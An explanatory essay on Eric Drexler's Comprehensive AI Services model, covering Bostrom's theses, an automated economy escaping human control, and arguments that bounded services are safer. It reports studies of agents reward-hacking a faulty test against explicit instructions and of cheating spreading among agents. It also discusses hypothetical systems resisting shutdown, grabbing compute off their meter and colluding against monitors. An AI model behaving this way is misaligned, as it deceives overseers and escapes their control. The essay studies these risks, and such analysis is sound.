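# Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model and the worry about an automated economy escaping human control

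## What do the services model and the worry about an automated economy say?

Comprehensive AI Services is a model of advanced artificial intelligence that Eric Drexler, an engineer previously known for his work on nanotechnology, set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In the model, superhuman ability comes from a growing pool of separate AI systems, each of which does a limited job for somebody. Some of those jobs are building more AI systems. No single system has to be able to do everything or have its own plans for the world. Drexler was arguing against an older expectation that the decisive event in AI would be the arrival of a single, very intelligent machine that pursued its own goals.

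The worry about an automated economy is that companies might hand their work to AI, then their management, then their ownership, and that each step might be a sensible business decision. The result could be an economy that grows quickly but does little for people. This could happen without any machine rebelling or seizing power, so showing that no single AI will take over does not resolve the worry.

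### The single self-improving agent

The older expectation goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. Good favoured doing so, and the essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and the danger is that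 it might not be. Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), quoted the passage and complained that Good had not followed it through. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good described the machine's ability without specifying what it would try to do. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed its goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He considered an agent whose goals have no natural limit and which is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent would have a very strong reason to make itself more intelligent, because the extra intelligence might give it a decisive advantage over everyone else and let it shape the future of life from Earth to suit its goals. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals and can settle global policy alone. In this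 version of Good's argument, the feedback loop runs inside one machine with one purpose. Bostrom developed the case further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to which Drexler responds directly in parts of his report.

### Agents, utility functions and Bostrom's two theses

People who work on AI do not agree on a sharp definition of an agent. In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) offered a working definition in which a system is an agent if it makes most sense to think of it as directed toward goals, and if it plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car is an agent by this test because it has a destination, picks a route and brakes for pedestrians. It is a modest agent, since it has nothing left to do when it arrives. Bostrom describes a general agent, with broad abilities and open-ended goals, which Drexler calls an "AGI (artificial general intelligence)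 agent".

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent with a utility function U chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. Suppose a self-driving car has to reach a railway station. The motorway takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten and 60 minutes otherwise, while the side roads always take 30. If the utility function subtracts a point for every minute, the motorway scores 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−60) = −24 and the side roads score −30, so the car takes the motorway. If the function instead gives 1 for catching a train that leaves in 45 minutes and 0 for missing it, the motorway scores 0.9 and the side roads score 1, so the car takes the side roads, even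 though its knowledge of the roads is the same.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. People often cite the theorem as one reason to expect advanced AI to resemble Bostrom's agent. Drexler points out that even a system that never acts, or acts only once, satisfies the conditions, because it cannot contradict itself. The fact that a utility function can describe a system is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the system aims to change the world.

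Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any degree of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. One of Bostrom's examples is an extremely intelligent AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and that skill does not determine what the plans are for. There are small exceptions; for instance, a very unintelligent system could not hold very complicated goals. The thesis is only about what is possible, not which goals real systems are likely to have, though Bostrom thinks a goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human values.

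Convergent instrumental goals are aims that help with almost any final goal. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi forever will calculate more digits if it has more computers, and none if somebody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire computers and keep people away from the switch, although its designers gave it neither aim. Bostrom lists five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. These goals don't have to feel like urges. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return, which people do because trouble with the tax office would interfere with so many of their other goals.

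Together, the two theses explain why a machine could be dangerous without being hostile. The pi machine might cooperate with people for years, but would stop as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them. Bostrom stated some limits to this conclusion. An agent competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to expand, and he conceded that the strategic complications in such a world were not well understood. That uncertainty matters a great deal if the future holds many capable systems rather than one.

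The argument also applies only to goals that reach some way into the future. Even a small goal can be unsafe. In Bostrom's example, an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the count, gathering more resources for each round of checks, because every check makes it slightly more certain and sacrifices nothing it values. A bounded task therefore needs limits on time and resources as well as on the thing to be made, so that the system has nothing further to achieve when either runs out.

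### The services model

Drexler uses "AI service" to mean an AI system that performs a bounded task, delivering a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. His usual example is machine translation. A system translates chemistry textbooks better if it has learned chemistry, and translating novels takes a good deal of knowledge about human motives. The best possible translator would therefore know an enormous amount about the world, but its task would still end once it had produced the translation.

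Drexler set out the general argument as a few questions and answers in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico. AI systems come from research and development. They perform tasks, and in time they will be able to perform the tasks that humans now do. Research and development is itself "a bunch of tasks to automate". As AI takes over more of those tasks, AI technology improves faster, and the range of available services widens toward everything that anyone might ask for. If a service is missing, other services can build it. Drexler counts this open-ended capacity to produce new services as general intelligence, even though no single system need have it, and a slogan on the slides gives "comprehensive" the role that "general" has in AGI.

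In this model, AI still speeds up the improvement of AI, perhaps very fast, as in Good's feedback loop. Drexler drops the assumption that the loop has to run inside one agent that keeps rewriting itself. Agents are still one kind of product among others, and Drexler accepts that people could use a pool of services to build dangerous ones. The slides label the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". It is both a claim about where AI development is heading and advice to keep it heading there. If developers turned toward general agents after all, the claim would be wrong, but the advice might matter more than before.

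Around 1990, Drexler discussed a method for getting trustworthy answers from untrustworthy superintelligent systems with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write it up, which took him more than 25 years. Vinge reported in 1993 that Drexler expected superhuman machines and believed that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge thought this was hopeless because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out. Most of the 2019 report is about how to get superhuman work from systems that have no reason to escape, so it does not depend on better confinement.

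The report began as Google Docs that Drexler circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. He gave talks on the material at OpenAI and DeepMind. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Drexler worked across the hall from Bostrom, published the collection as a technical report in January 2019. Many of its forty sections overlap, and Drexler admits he made only a modest effort to keep the terminology consistent. The report has no single canonical statement of the model, but several with slightly different emphases.

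Drexler abbreviates the model to CAIS. The same initials belong to the Center for AI Safety, an unrelated nonprofit in San Francisco.

### The automated economy

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the economic worry with a story about a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, everyone involved is a person with their own purposes. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys a car to take her child to football practice. Then algorithms replace the inventor and the chief executive, and robots replace the workers. Each change raises profits. An automated investment fund becomes the owner, and the customers are now other automated firms, which need batteries for the lorries that carry their raw materials. If the same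 thing happens everywhere, the result is what Alexander calls an ascended economy, with mines, factories and rising output that serve hardly anyone. Alexander presents this as speculation and does not expect it to happen, mainly because he thinks a laboratory would produce a superintelligence before anyone had time to build an economy around it. Other writers worry about a broader process called gradual disempowerment, in which people also lose influence over culture and the state as AI replaces them in those roles.

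Drexler's model and Alexander's story can describe the same world. Drexler defines services as tasks that a system performs for a client, which may itself be software. Most of the systems in the battery company could meet that definition. One designs a battery, another assembles it, a third arranges delivery, and none has any aim beyond its task. But the chain of clients no longer ends with a person. The investment fund fits the definition less well, since making money has no natural stopping point, and Drexler singles out "money-maximizers" as a particularly difficult problem. Even if every service stayed within its bounds, that would not show that the economy as a whole still served human wishes.

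Drexler recognised much of this. In the preface he judges problems about what advanced AI might choose to do to be relatively tractable, and says that this shifts attention to "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities". In the 2018 talk he said he tended to worry more about whether organisations were themselves aligned with general goals than about whether they would make aligned AI. He also finds all five of Bostrom's convergent goals at work in the present world economy, where competition rewards firms that survive, improve their technology and accumulate resources. He regards these as tendencies of a diffuse system, and compares calling them a "will" to saying that an ecosystem has one.

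That is a fair reply to anyone who suspects a hidden superintelligent agent inside the economy, and one route to catastrophe does become less likely if no general agent takes over. But it does little to address the battery company example, because Alexander's story needs no such agent, at least in its early stages. The preface then turns to human choices, assuming that people will still make the ones that matter. In Alexander's story, people give up those choices one at a time because each step is profitable.

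## How would many specialised services add up to general intelligence?

The services model depends most on the work of building AI, because that is how the pool of services gains the ability to do tasks it can't yet do. Drexler therefore starts with the automation of AI research and arrives at general intelligence from there.

### Automating AI research

Drexler argues that advances in AI will make it possible to gradually automate and speed up all human tasks. Because the parts of AI research and development that machines do not yet do are human tasks, he concludes that these advances will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research and development.

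The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the first line, which Drexler introduces "by hypothesis". He is addressing people who already expect machines to match humans at everything, and showing them what follows. In his 2018 talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing hyperparameters, the settings developers fix before they train a network, was laborious and would need human judgement. He answered, "Do you take AI seriously or not?", and DeepMind then published a paper in which an automated method did the job better than people. Someone who rejects the first line can reject the conclusion too, but a weaker version still holds, because AI that can do many research tasks but not all of them still makes research faster.

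How much automation speeds up research depends on the tasks that still need people. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for running experiments and four for deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI cut the six weeks to almost nothing, the project would still take four, and speeding up the experiments further would no longer help. Most of Drexler's examples from 2017 involve this experimental work. Automated searches had found better network designs and training rules, but people still had to define the range of possibilities that each search covered. Drexler expected basic innovations to need human insight for some time. He thought early gains would come from testing human ideas more quickly, and that people would gradually move from technical work to describing what they wanted and judging the results.

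### Improvement without a self-improving system

A laboratory might use four AI systems, one to search for better network designs, one to prepare training data, one to write tests and one to lay out computer chips. When the first finds a better design, the laboratory uses it to train a replacement for the system that prepares data. The replacement produces better data, which the laboratory uses to train a new design-searcher, and that system finds an even better design. Each round starts with better tools than the last, so the technology improves recursively, as in Good's intelligence explosion. But no system has rewritten itself, and the design-searcher doesn't need to be able to design chips. Drexler points out that human AI researchers already work like this, advancing the field through loosely connected projects without anyone coordinating them all.

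Drexler argues that putting the whole loop inside one machine would not remove any of its tasks. A self-improving agent would need all the abilities of the four systems, and would also have to combine them and act on its own. He also points out that, in the usual story of an AI takeover, the machine becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at seizing power. At that earlier stage, its makers could already use it for ordinary research tasks, where it would be extremely useful. This is a good argument that fast progress does not require a self-improving agent, though people might build one anyway.

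The speed of the loop depends partly on how long each round takes. Suppose the first round takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, never passes 24 months, so an unlimited number of rounds would fit into two years. If every round takes at least a month, because models need training and testing, at most 24 rounds fit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues more generally that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time for one round falls rapidly toward zero, though growth could still be faster than exponential. Drexler tries to keep slow steps out of the loop by distinguishing basic research, whose products feed back into research, from applications such as a medical service. Applications need a lot of human involvement, but they use the results of the loop without slowing it down.

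Others expect the loop to speed up progress much less. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to AI development, but that adding computing power and agents will also increase waste and repetition, so that progress looks closer to linear than exponential. This is compatible with Drexler's model, since he assumes nothing about how fast or in what order tasks are automated.

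*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) raises a more awkward objection, that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every domain. Drexler partly agrees. He says that a perfectly general learning method would make any given skill learnable but would not itself supply the skill, because learning also takes time, information and computing power. A laboratory with fully automated AI research would therefore still have to build its translation and chemistry services, and for each it would need suitable data and some way of telling good work from bad. The three-line argument shows that such a laboratory could build services quickly, but Drexler needs a further argument to show that it could succeed in every domain.

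### Learning, development and function

People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even if she can't yet do much, and a senior engineer intelligent because she solves hard problems, which she could still do if an injury stopped her forming new memories. Learning and competence are so closely connected in humans that using one word for both rarely causes trouble. AI developers routinely separate them. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside a network until the network performs well. The developers can then freeze those numbers and release software that performs without learning anything further. They can do this even with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, because the finished product runs without that signal.

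Good and Bostrom both defined superintelligence by what a system can do, but Drexler thinks people then assume that it must also learn as it acts, and so might turn into something unexpected. In his model, the learning can happen separately, which often has practical advantages. Suppose a rare road event happens once every million miles. A self-driving car that covers 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once a century, while a fleet of 100,000 would meet it about a thousand times a year. The manufacturer can collect those cases, train one improved version, test it and send it to every car. With N cars, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N as long as it would with one car, and each car's share of the training cost is also 1/N as large.

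However, separating learning from work is a choice. A system that keeps notes, or reads up on a subject halfway through a job, is learning while it works even if its network's weights stay fixed, and many useful jobs call for this kind of learning.

Drexler separates development from application for similar reasons, writing that "stable systems build stable systems". A translation service does not need to be able to build translation services. Developers can use a great deal of computing power to make a translator that then needs very little for each sentence, and they can test it thoroughly before anyone relies on it.

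The model also separates what a service does from how it does it. A client who orders a translation, for example, need not know whether one network or twenty produced it. Software engineers have long specified what a component must deliver and left its inner workings open, so that they can later replace it without rebuilding everything else. Drexler applies the same approach to intelligence. He starts with a behaviour that a client wants and asks what could produce it, whereas writers on superintelligence had usually started with a powerful system and asked how it would behave.

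The number of services need not match the number of AI systems. In his 2023 review of the report, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler recalls that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Large language models turned out to provide many services from one general technology. The main complaint in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* is that the report neglected such foundation models. The definition of a service still holds, but Drexler's account of the kind of system that would provide the services needed changing.

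### Matching requests to services

A pool of services is useful only if requests reach the right ones. Human organisations already direct work to the right specialists. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but it would gain little by merging those jobs, because each uses knowledge that the others mostly don't need. Managers need only some of that knowledge to coordinate the work.

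Drexler also pointed to division of labour inside a neural network. In a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of the system's thousands of small networks. These networks came to handle different features of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning them specialities. The example shows that specialisation can help even within a task that looks indivisible. It is weaker evidence for separately built services, because the small networks learned together as parts of one model.

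To connect requests with services on a large scale, Drexler suggests representing both as vectors, or lists of numbers. Networks can learn to produce these lists so that similar things get similar numbers. A common measure of similarity between a request q and a service k is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| × |k|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the lengths of the vectors. A simple example might use three numbers, for translation, image reading and medicine. A request to translate a hospital letter could be (0.8, 0, 0.6). A general translator at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.80 and an X-ray reader at (0, 0.8, 0.6) scores 0.36, so the request goes to the translator. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers, which rarely have such clear meanings individually. A vector could reflect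 the subject, the kind of output, the acceptable delay and whether a mistake would be dangerous. Drexler cites a method that makes the search practical, finding the hundred nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. The Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to match customers with products on a scale of billions.

Drexler calls the space of all possible requests "task-space". Each service covers a region of it, like a tile on a floor, and broader services are larger tiles. A gap between tiles is a task that no existing service does well. In the toy example, if the operator required a score of at least 0.9 for medical documents, the general translator would fail and the hospital letter would fall into a gap.

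Drexler imagines a second layer of tiles behind the first, made up of services that build services. One might train the general translator further on medical texts. He describes such a builder as a large tile with a long delay, because the first customer has to wait for the data and the training, while later customers get the finished service at once. If further training is not enough, the request passes to a still broader and more expensive layer, where research systems look for new network designs, training methods and sources of data.

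Building the medical translator would itself be a series of tasks. One service would ask the hospital what it needs and clarify details, such as whether to keep the German names of drugs. Others would propose designs, build candidate systems and test them for faults. After release, monitoring services would collect doctors' corrections for the next version. Each task has a definite end, and together they add a new ability to the pool of services.

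Defining distance in task-space is difficult because two requests can concern the same subject but need quite different skills. Drexler wants distances that predict how well a service will perform, which a system could learn from records of services attempting tasks. A really new task has no such records, so matching is likely to be least reliable when it is most important to detect that no existing service is suitable. Drexler presents task-space primarily as a way of thinking about broad ability, and says it would remain useful for that purpose even if engineers found a better way to route requests. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* concedes that the original picture was relatively "flat", with requests going straight to the nearest service. Drexler now thinks that fairly stable chains of delegation, as in an organisation, are closer to how developers build these systems.

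In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay from June 2025, Drexler gives the coordinating job to a general model, which interprets a request, keeps track of the context and chooses which specialists to call. Generality becomes a speciality of its own. He supports this arrangement by comparing the computing needed to train large and small models. That computing grows with a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) multiplied by the amount of training data. Developers usually increase the two together, so the computing grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Training one model with 500 billion parameters therefore takes about as much computing as training 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. In total, the 100 models have ten times as many parameters as the single large one, and the 10,000 have a hundred times as many.

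This calculation overstates the advantage, since every specialised model has to relearn some of the same language and general knowledge. Drexler also warns that it covers only computing. Somebody who knows cardiology has to choose the data for a cardiology model and check its answers, and he blames the slow spread of specialised models on the shortage of such people inside AI companies. He expects AI assistants to reduce this obstacle by guiding doctors and engineers through training models themselves.

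### Biomedical research and the order to cure cancer

Drexler tests the model on an example that AI safety writers had used to show how dangerous a superintelligent agent could be. In an early draft of *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the land with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. Adding "without causing harm" helps only if someone can specify harm, which seems to require a complete account of human welfare that includes everything the system must not sacrifice.

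Drexler responds with the example of biomedical research, which includes laboratory science, decisions about money and priorities, clinical practice and public oversight, each containing many jobs. Suppose that AI systems are looking for a drug against a particular tumour. One models the biology and suggests a protein to attack. Another designs molecules that might block the protein, a third plans experiments that suit a particular laboratory's equipment and budget, and a fourth writes up the results. The system designing molecules needs some measure of whether a molecule blocks the protein and whether it is likely to be poisonous, but neither it nor the system writing up the results needs a theory of human welfare.

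The drug then has to compete with other projects for money. AI systems could describe the likely costs of each proposal and its consequences for patients, and a research council or a company could choose among the proposals. Regulators decide whether human trials may go ahead. Physicians and patients decide whether to use the drug, perhaps with much better advice than they get now. Citizens' groups and legislatures can object to the whole programme or change the rules. The law already requires human oversight at most of these steps, so Drexler counts it as part of the job. AI could help by predicting which details of a complicated plan people would care about and pointing them out.

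In this arrangement, the goal of curing cancer belongs to the research programme as a whole, and nobody orders a single system to achieve it. People and institutions keep interpreting the goal as they go. Drexler also observes that developers do not need a formal definition of a task to automate it well. Machine translation, for example, works although no one has written down exactly what a good translation is.

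The reply succeeds against Soares's example as stated, because an all-purpose agent with one vast goal is a strange way to organise medicine. But somebody still has to judge what best serves human welfare when choosing, for example, between a drug for a rare childhood cancer and a cheaper test for a common one. Drexler leaves such decisions with research councils, regulators and patients, so his solution is only as good as those institutions and depends on their continuing to work.

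By 2025, researchers had moved toward building the scientific part of this picture. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes Biomni, a system from a group at Stanford in which a language model coordinates 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. An AI agent helped assemble the collection. Drexler emphasises that the whole can do far more than any of its parts. Unlike his 2019 example, Biomni uses a single general model to choose among the tools, and it has no counterpart to the funders, regulators and patients.

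### What "comprehensive" claims

Drexler explained in the 2018 talk that he chose "comprehensive" over "general" because people who say "AGI" usually mean an agent. Together, the services are supposed to be able to do everything an AGI agent could, including engineering design, scientific inquiry and long-term planning. Drexler therefore disagrees with the writers he criticises much more about how these abilities fit together than about how far they extend.

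Drexler usually describes the services as "asymptotically comprehensive", meaning that their range keeps widening and the quality of each keeps rising, with no fixed limit. When an audience member asked about the phrase, he admitted that he was probably abusing the mathematical term. He does not mean that a service for every task will exist on a particular date. A pool of services could be comprehensive in his sense while many gaps remained, as long as it could keep filling them.

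Whether a comprehensive pool of services counts as general intelligence depends on what we expect general intelligence to do. By Drexler's definition, a pool that can build any missing service qualifies. Someone else might expect a generally intelligent system to cope with a new situation on the spot. A person whose car breaks down in a foreign country can improvise with what she knows about engines, money and strangers. A pool of services might match her if it already had a good coordinator and suitable services, but if it first had to train a new one, the help could come too late. That delay hardly matters when designing a drug over several years, but in a fast-moving emergency it could give a single system with broad abilities a real advantage.

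### Description and recommendation

The descriptive part of the model covered AI as it stood in 2019. Automated tools were already doing some of the research, and the products translated, steered cars and recognised faces. This description was largely right, and readers could check all of it at the time.

Drexler recommended that developers deliberately keep to this pattern as their systems became more powerful, by building systems for particular tasks, keeping development separate from use, and having some systems check the work of others. He thought this would be safer than building general agents, and he hoped that guidelines could encourage it. He considered it fortunate that the advice matched what developers were already doing, because they would adopt safety measures more readily if those measures did not slow them down.

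Drexler words his forecast less firmly than his description or his advice. He writes that broad superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents. Showing that they could requires evidence that the method works and does not cost too much, while showing that they will also requires knowing what companies and governments want to build. The research automation argument and the task-space model mostly support "could". In 2023, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* criticised research groups for still aspiring to build unitary superintelligent agents while warning of the dangers.

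## Why did Drexler expect services to be safer than a single agent?

Drexler's advice to build services instead of general agents is only worth following if services are safer. He gives several reasons to think they are in his 2019 report. Some concern what a single service could gain by misbehaving, and others concern how services would behave together. The reasons about group behavior have become easier to test, because developers now run AI agents in teams of hundreds and researchers can record what the agents do.

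### Bounded tasks

Drexler finds reassurance in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is usually read as a warning that a very intelligent machine need not have good goals. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, then a superintelligent system can have translating one sentence as its only goal. Pursuing convergent instrumental goals would not help such a system. More computers next year cannot improve a translation due this afternoon, and planning to get them would take time away from translating.

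Minsky gave Drexler a counterexample in conversation around 1990. Playing the best possible game of chess sounds like a narrow goal, but it could justify converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. Like Bostrom's order for 32 paperclips, the goal sets no limit on effort. Finding the best move within three minutes on one particular computer does set a limit, and it rules out taking over a second computer.

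Drexler thinks practical tasks nearly always have limits like these, or can easily be given them, because customers want results soon and at a reasonable price. He says the same of the tasks of building, monitoring and upgrading a service.

The logic is sound, but some tasks are less bounded than others. Running a company's supply chain for a year on a budget of a billion dollars has a deadline, a spending limit and a defined scope. Gaining power over suppliers in the first month could still help a system do that job. Also, under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligent system with a bounded goal is possible, but developers train a system until it scores well, and the thesis doesn't guarantee that the result will pursue only the task they had in mind.

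### Optimisation as a constraint

Drexler argues that stronger optimisation can make a system safer when its task is bounded. Writers on AI risk often treat strong optimisation as dangerous in itself, since a system that searches harder for ways to reach its goal may find ways that nobody wanted. Drexler's point is that optimising a system for one job makes it less suited to others. A race car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers because engineers optimised it for speed. Well-optimised components of an AI development system would likewise have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". For this to work, the objective has to be bounded in space, time and scope, and the measure of success has to penalise resource use and side effects that people would mind.

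Much depends on the penalty for computing time. Suppose a translation system can check its work once, check it three times, or take over a data centre and check it a thousand times. Its score is the quality of the translation out of 100, minus c points for every hour of computing.

| Plan | Hours | Quality | Score with c = 0 | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check once | 1 | 92 | 92 | 91 | 91.999 |
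| Check three times | 3 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 95.997 |
| Take over the data centre | 1,000 | 99.9 | 99.9 | −900.1 | 98.9 |

A more powerful search makes the system more certain to choose the best plan, whichever plan that is. With a penalty of one point per hour, the best plan is to check three times. Taking over the data centre is best if there is no penalty, or if the penalty is below about 0.004 points per hour, which is the 3.9 points of extra quality divided by the 997 extra hours.

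The penalty also has to cover all the machine time the system uses. If the system could run the thousand hours on somebody else's machines while its own meter showed three, the takeover would score 96.9 even at one point per hour, and would win again. Drexler's second penalty, for side effects, is meant to catch such cases, but applying it requires a way to tell which side effects people would mind.

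Drexler expected cost pressure to remove unneeded abilities as well as unneeded actions. An efficient translation system, he wrote, would never plan a vehicle's path. Foundation models have instead become broad, since developers can spread the cost of one model over many uses, and a model that translates can often plan a route too. Drexler did allow that developers could set the cost of computing above its market price purely to keep a system narrow. They could still do that, but safety would then be an added expense, whereas he had hoped it would result from making systems efficient.

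Developers can also restrict what a system knows. Drexler points out that nobody, however intelligent, could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from physics alone. A component cannot pass on information it never had, even if its messages to other components are unreadable. This limit holds whatever the system's goals are, as long as developers keep the information out.

### Predicting human approval

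Drexler proposes training a model to predict human approval and disapproval in order to find out which side effects people would mind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had remarked that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. News, court records, novels, advice columns and sitcoms could therefore serve as training data. Developers could also pay members of the public to invent cases that fool the model, and then train it on its mistakes.

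One system might propose a plan for a new bus network, and another might predict its consequences. The approval model would then estimate how people would react to those consequences, and might flag that the plan leaves a hospital without a bus. Because it relies on the other system's predictions, it can help guard against plans whose intended results people would object to, but it will miss harm that the other system failed to predict. Developers could build and test the approval model before they built any powerful agent, and then use it to restrain one.

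A planner that searches hard for plans an approval model will pass may also find the model's errors. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the model wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. Ten harmful plans are then approved, and if they look best to the planner, it will pick one of them. This is a reason to use the model as one check among several and to give the planner a bounded task.

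People also disagree about what they approve of. Drexler thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly straightforward for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. He hopes that approval models will rule out plans almost everybody would hate, such as kidnapping people for cancer research. Ruling out such plans would be valuable, but it would leave most questions about how an economy should treat people undecided.

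### Why a group of services is not one agent

Drexler thinks there is only an extraordinarily weak case that a large group of services, each safe on its own, would act together as one powerful agent. He says people discussing AI safety often assumed this would happen, but a group of rational agents need not maximise any utility function.

An old puzzle about voting shows that a group of services can have inconsistent preferences even when each service's own preferences are consistent. Suppose three services choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility function for the group would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible.

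Drexler adds that a client can ask one service a question and then ask its competitor what is wrong with the answer, which nobody can do with a single agent. Requests between services also leave a record. A system that organises food deliveries would have good reason to request cooking and transport, but if it asked for help making a nerve poison, a monitor could raise the alarm without understanding the rest of its reasoning.

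This shows that a group of services need not behave like a single maximiser. The group can still do great damage, as mobs and markets sometimes do. Drexler also notes that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler creatures, and says the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern".

### The argument about collusion

Drexler wants to use superintelligent systems to check one another, so he has to explain why they would not cooperate to deceive people. He considers "oracles", systems that only answer questions, and assumes that no single oracle can be trusted. Some oracles would propose answers and others would criticise those answers, and any one critic could expose a deceptive answer.

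Adding critics helps expose deception only if the critics differ. If each of ten critics has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a particular deception and they decide independently, the chance that they all let it pass is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If they are ten copies of one system with the same information, they may all decide the same way, and the chance could be as high as 70 per cent.

According to Drexler, collusion is hardest when there are many AI systems, a single defector can ruin the scheme, and the systems have different histories and opposing objectives. Collusion is also harder when each system makes one-off decisions that the others mostly cannot see, and when the systems know different things about their situation. He thinks developers would choose these conditions anyway, because several independent proposals give a better answer than one, a system needs only the information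 relevant to its task, and a trained network with no memory of earlier questions is easy to run.

A pessimist could imagine oracles intelligent enough to infer each other's existence and conspire without communicating. Drexler replies that such oracles would also infer that there are systems unlike themselves, including some meant to catch them, and would conclude that conspiracy was risky. He openly makes one large assumption, that developers can control what information reaches each system.

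### How cheating spread among coding agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how AI agents respond to each other's misbehaviour. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, used 20,111 agents from six leading models. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests grading it contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task honestly.

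In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In another, agents worked in teams and could open a shared file of their colleagues' earlier programs, which an automatic check had marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating program marked accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest programs. Even with an empty file, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading a sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

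Catching the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. Warnings from honest colleagues worked much better if they came before the file showed the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if it was already marked as accepted.

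Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours without labels. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. In these networks, however, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

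Cheating spread among these agents without their conspiring, because one agent's cheating made the next agent's more likely. Drexler's argument is about systems that deliberately cooperate to deceive, but critics that copy each other's mistakes would also stop being independent.

The experiments were narrow in scope. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and the first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model. The remaining experiments showed large differences between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent in an older OpenAI model and from 17 to 58 per cent in a newer one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

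### The July 2026 incident

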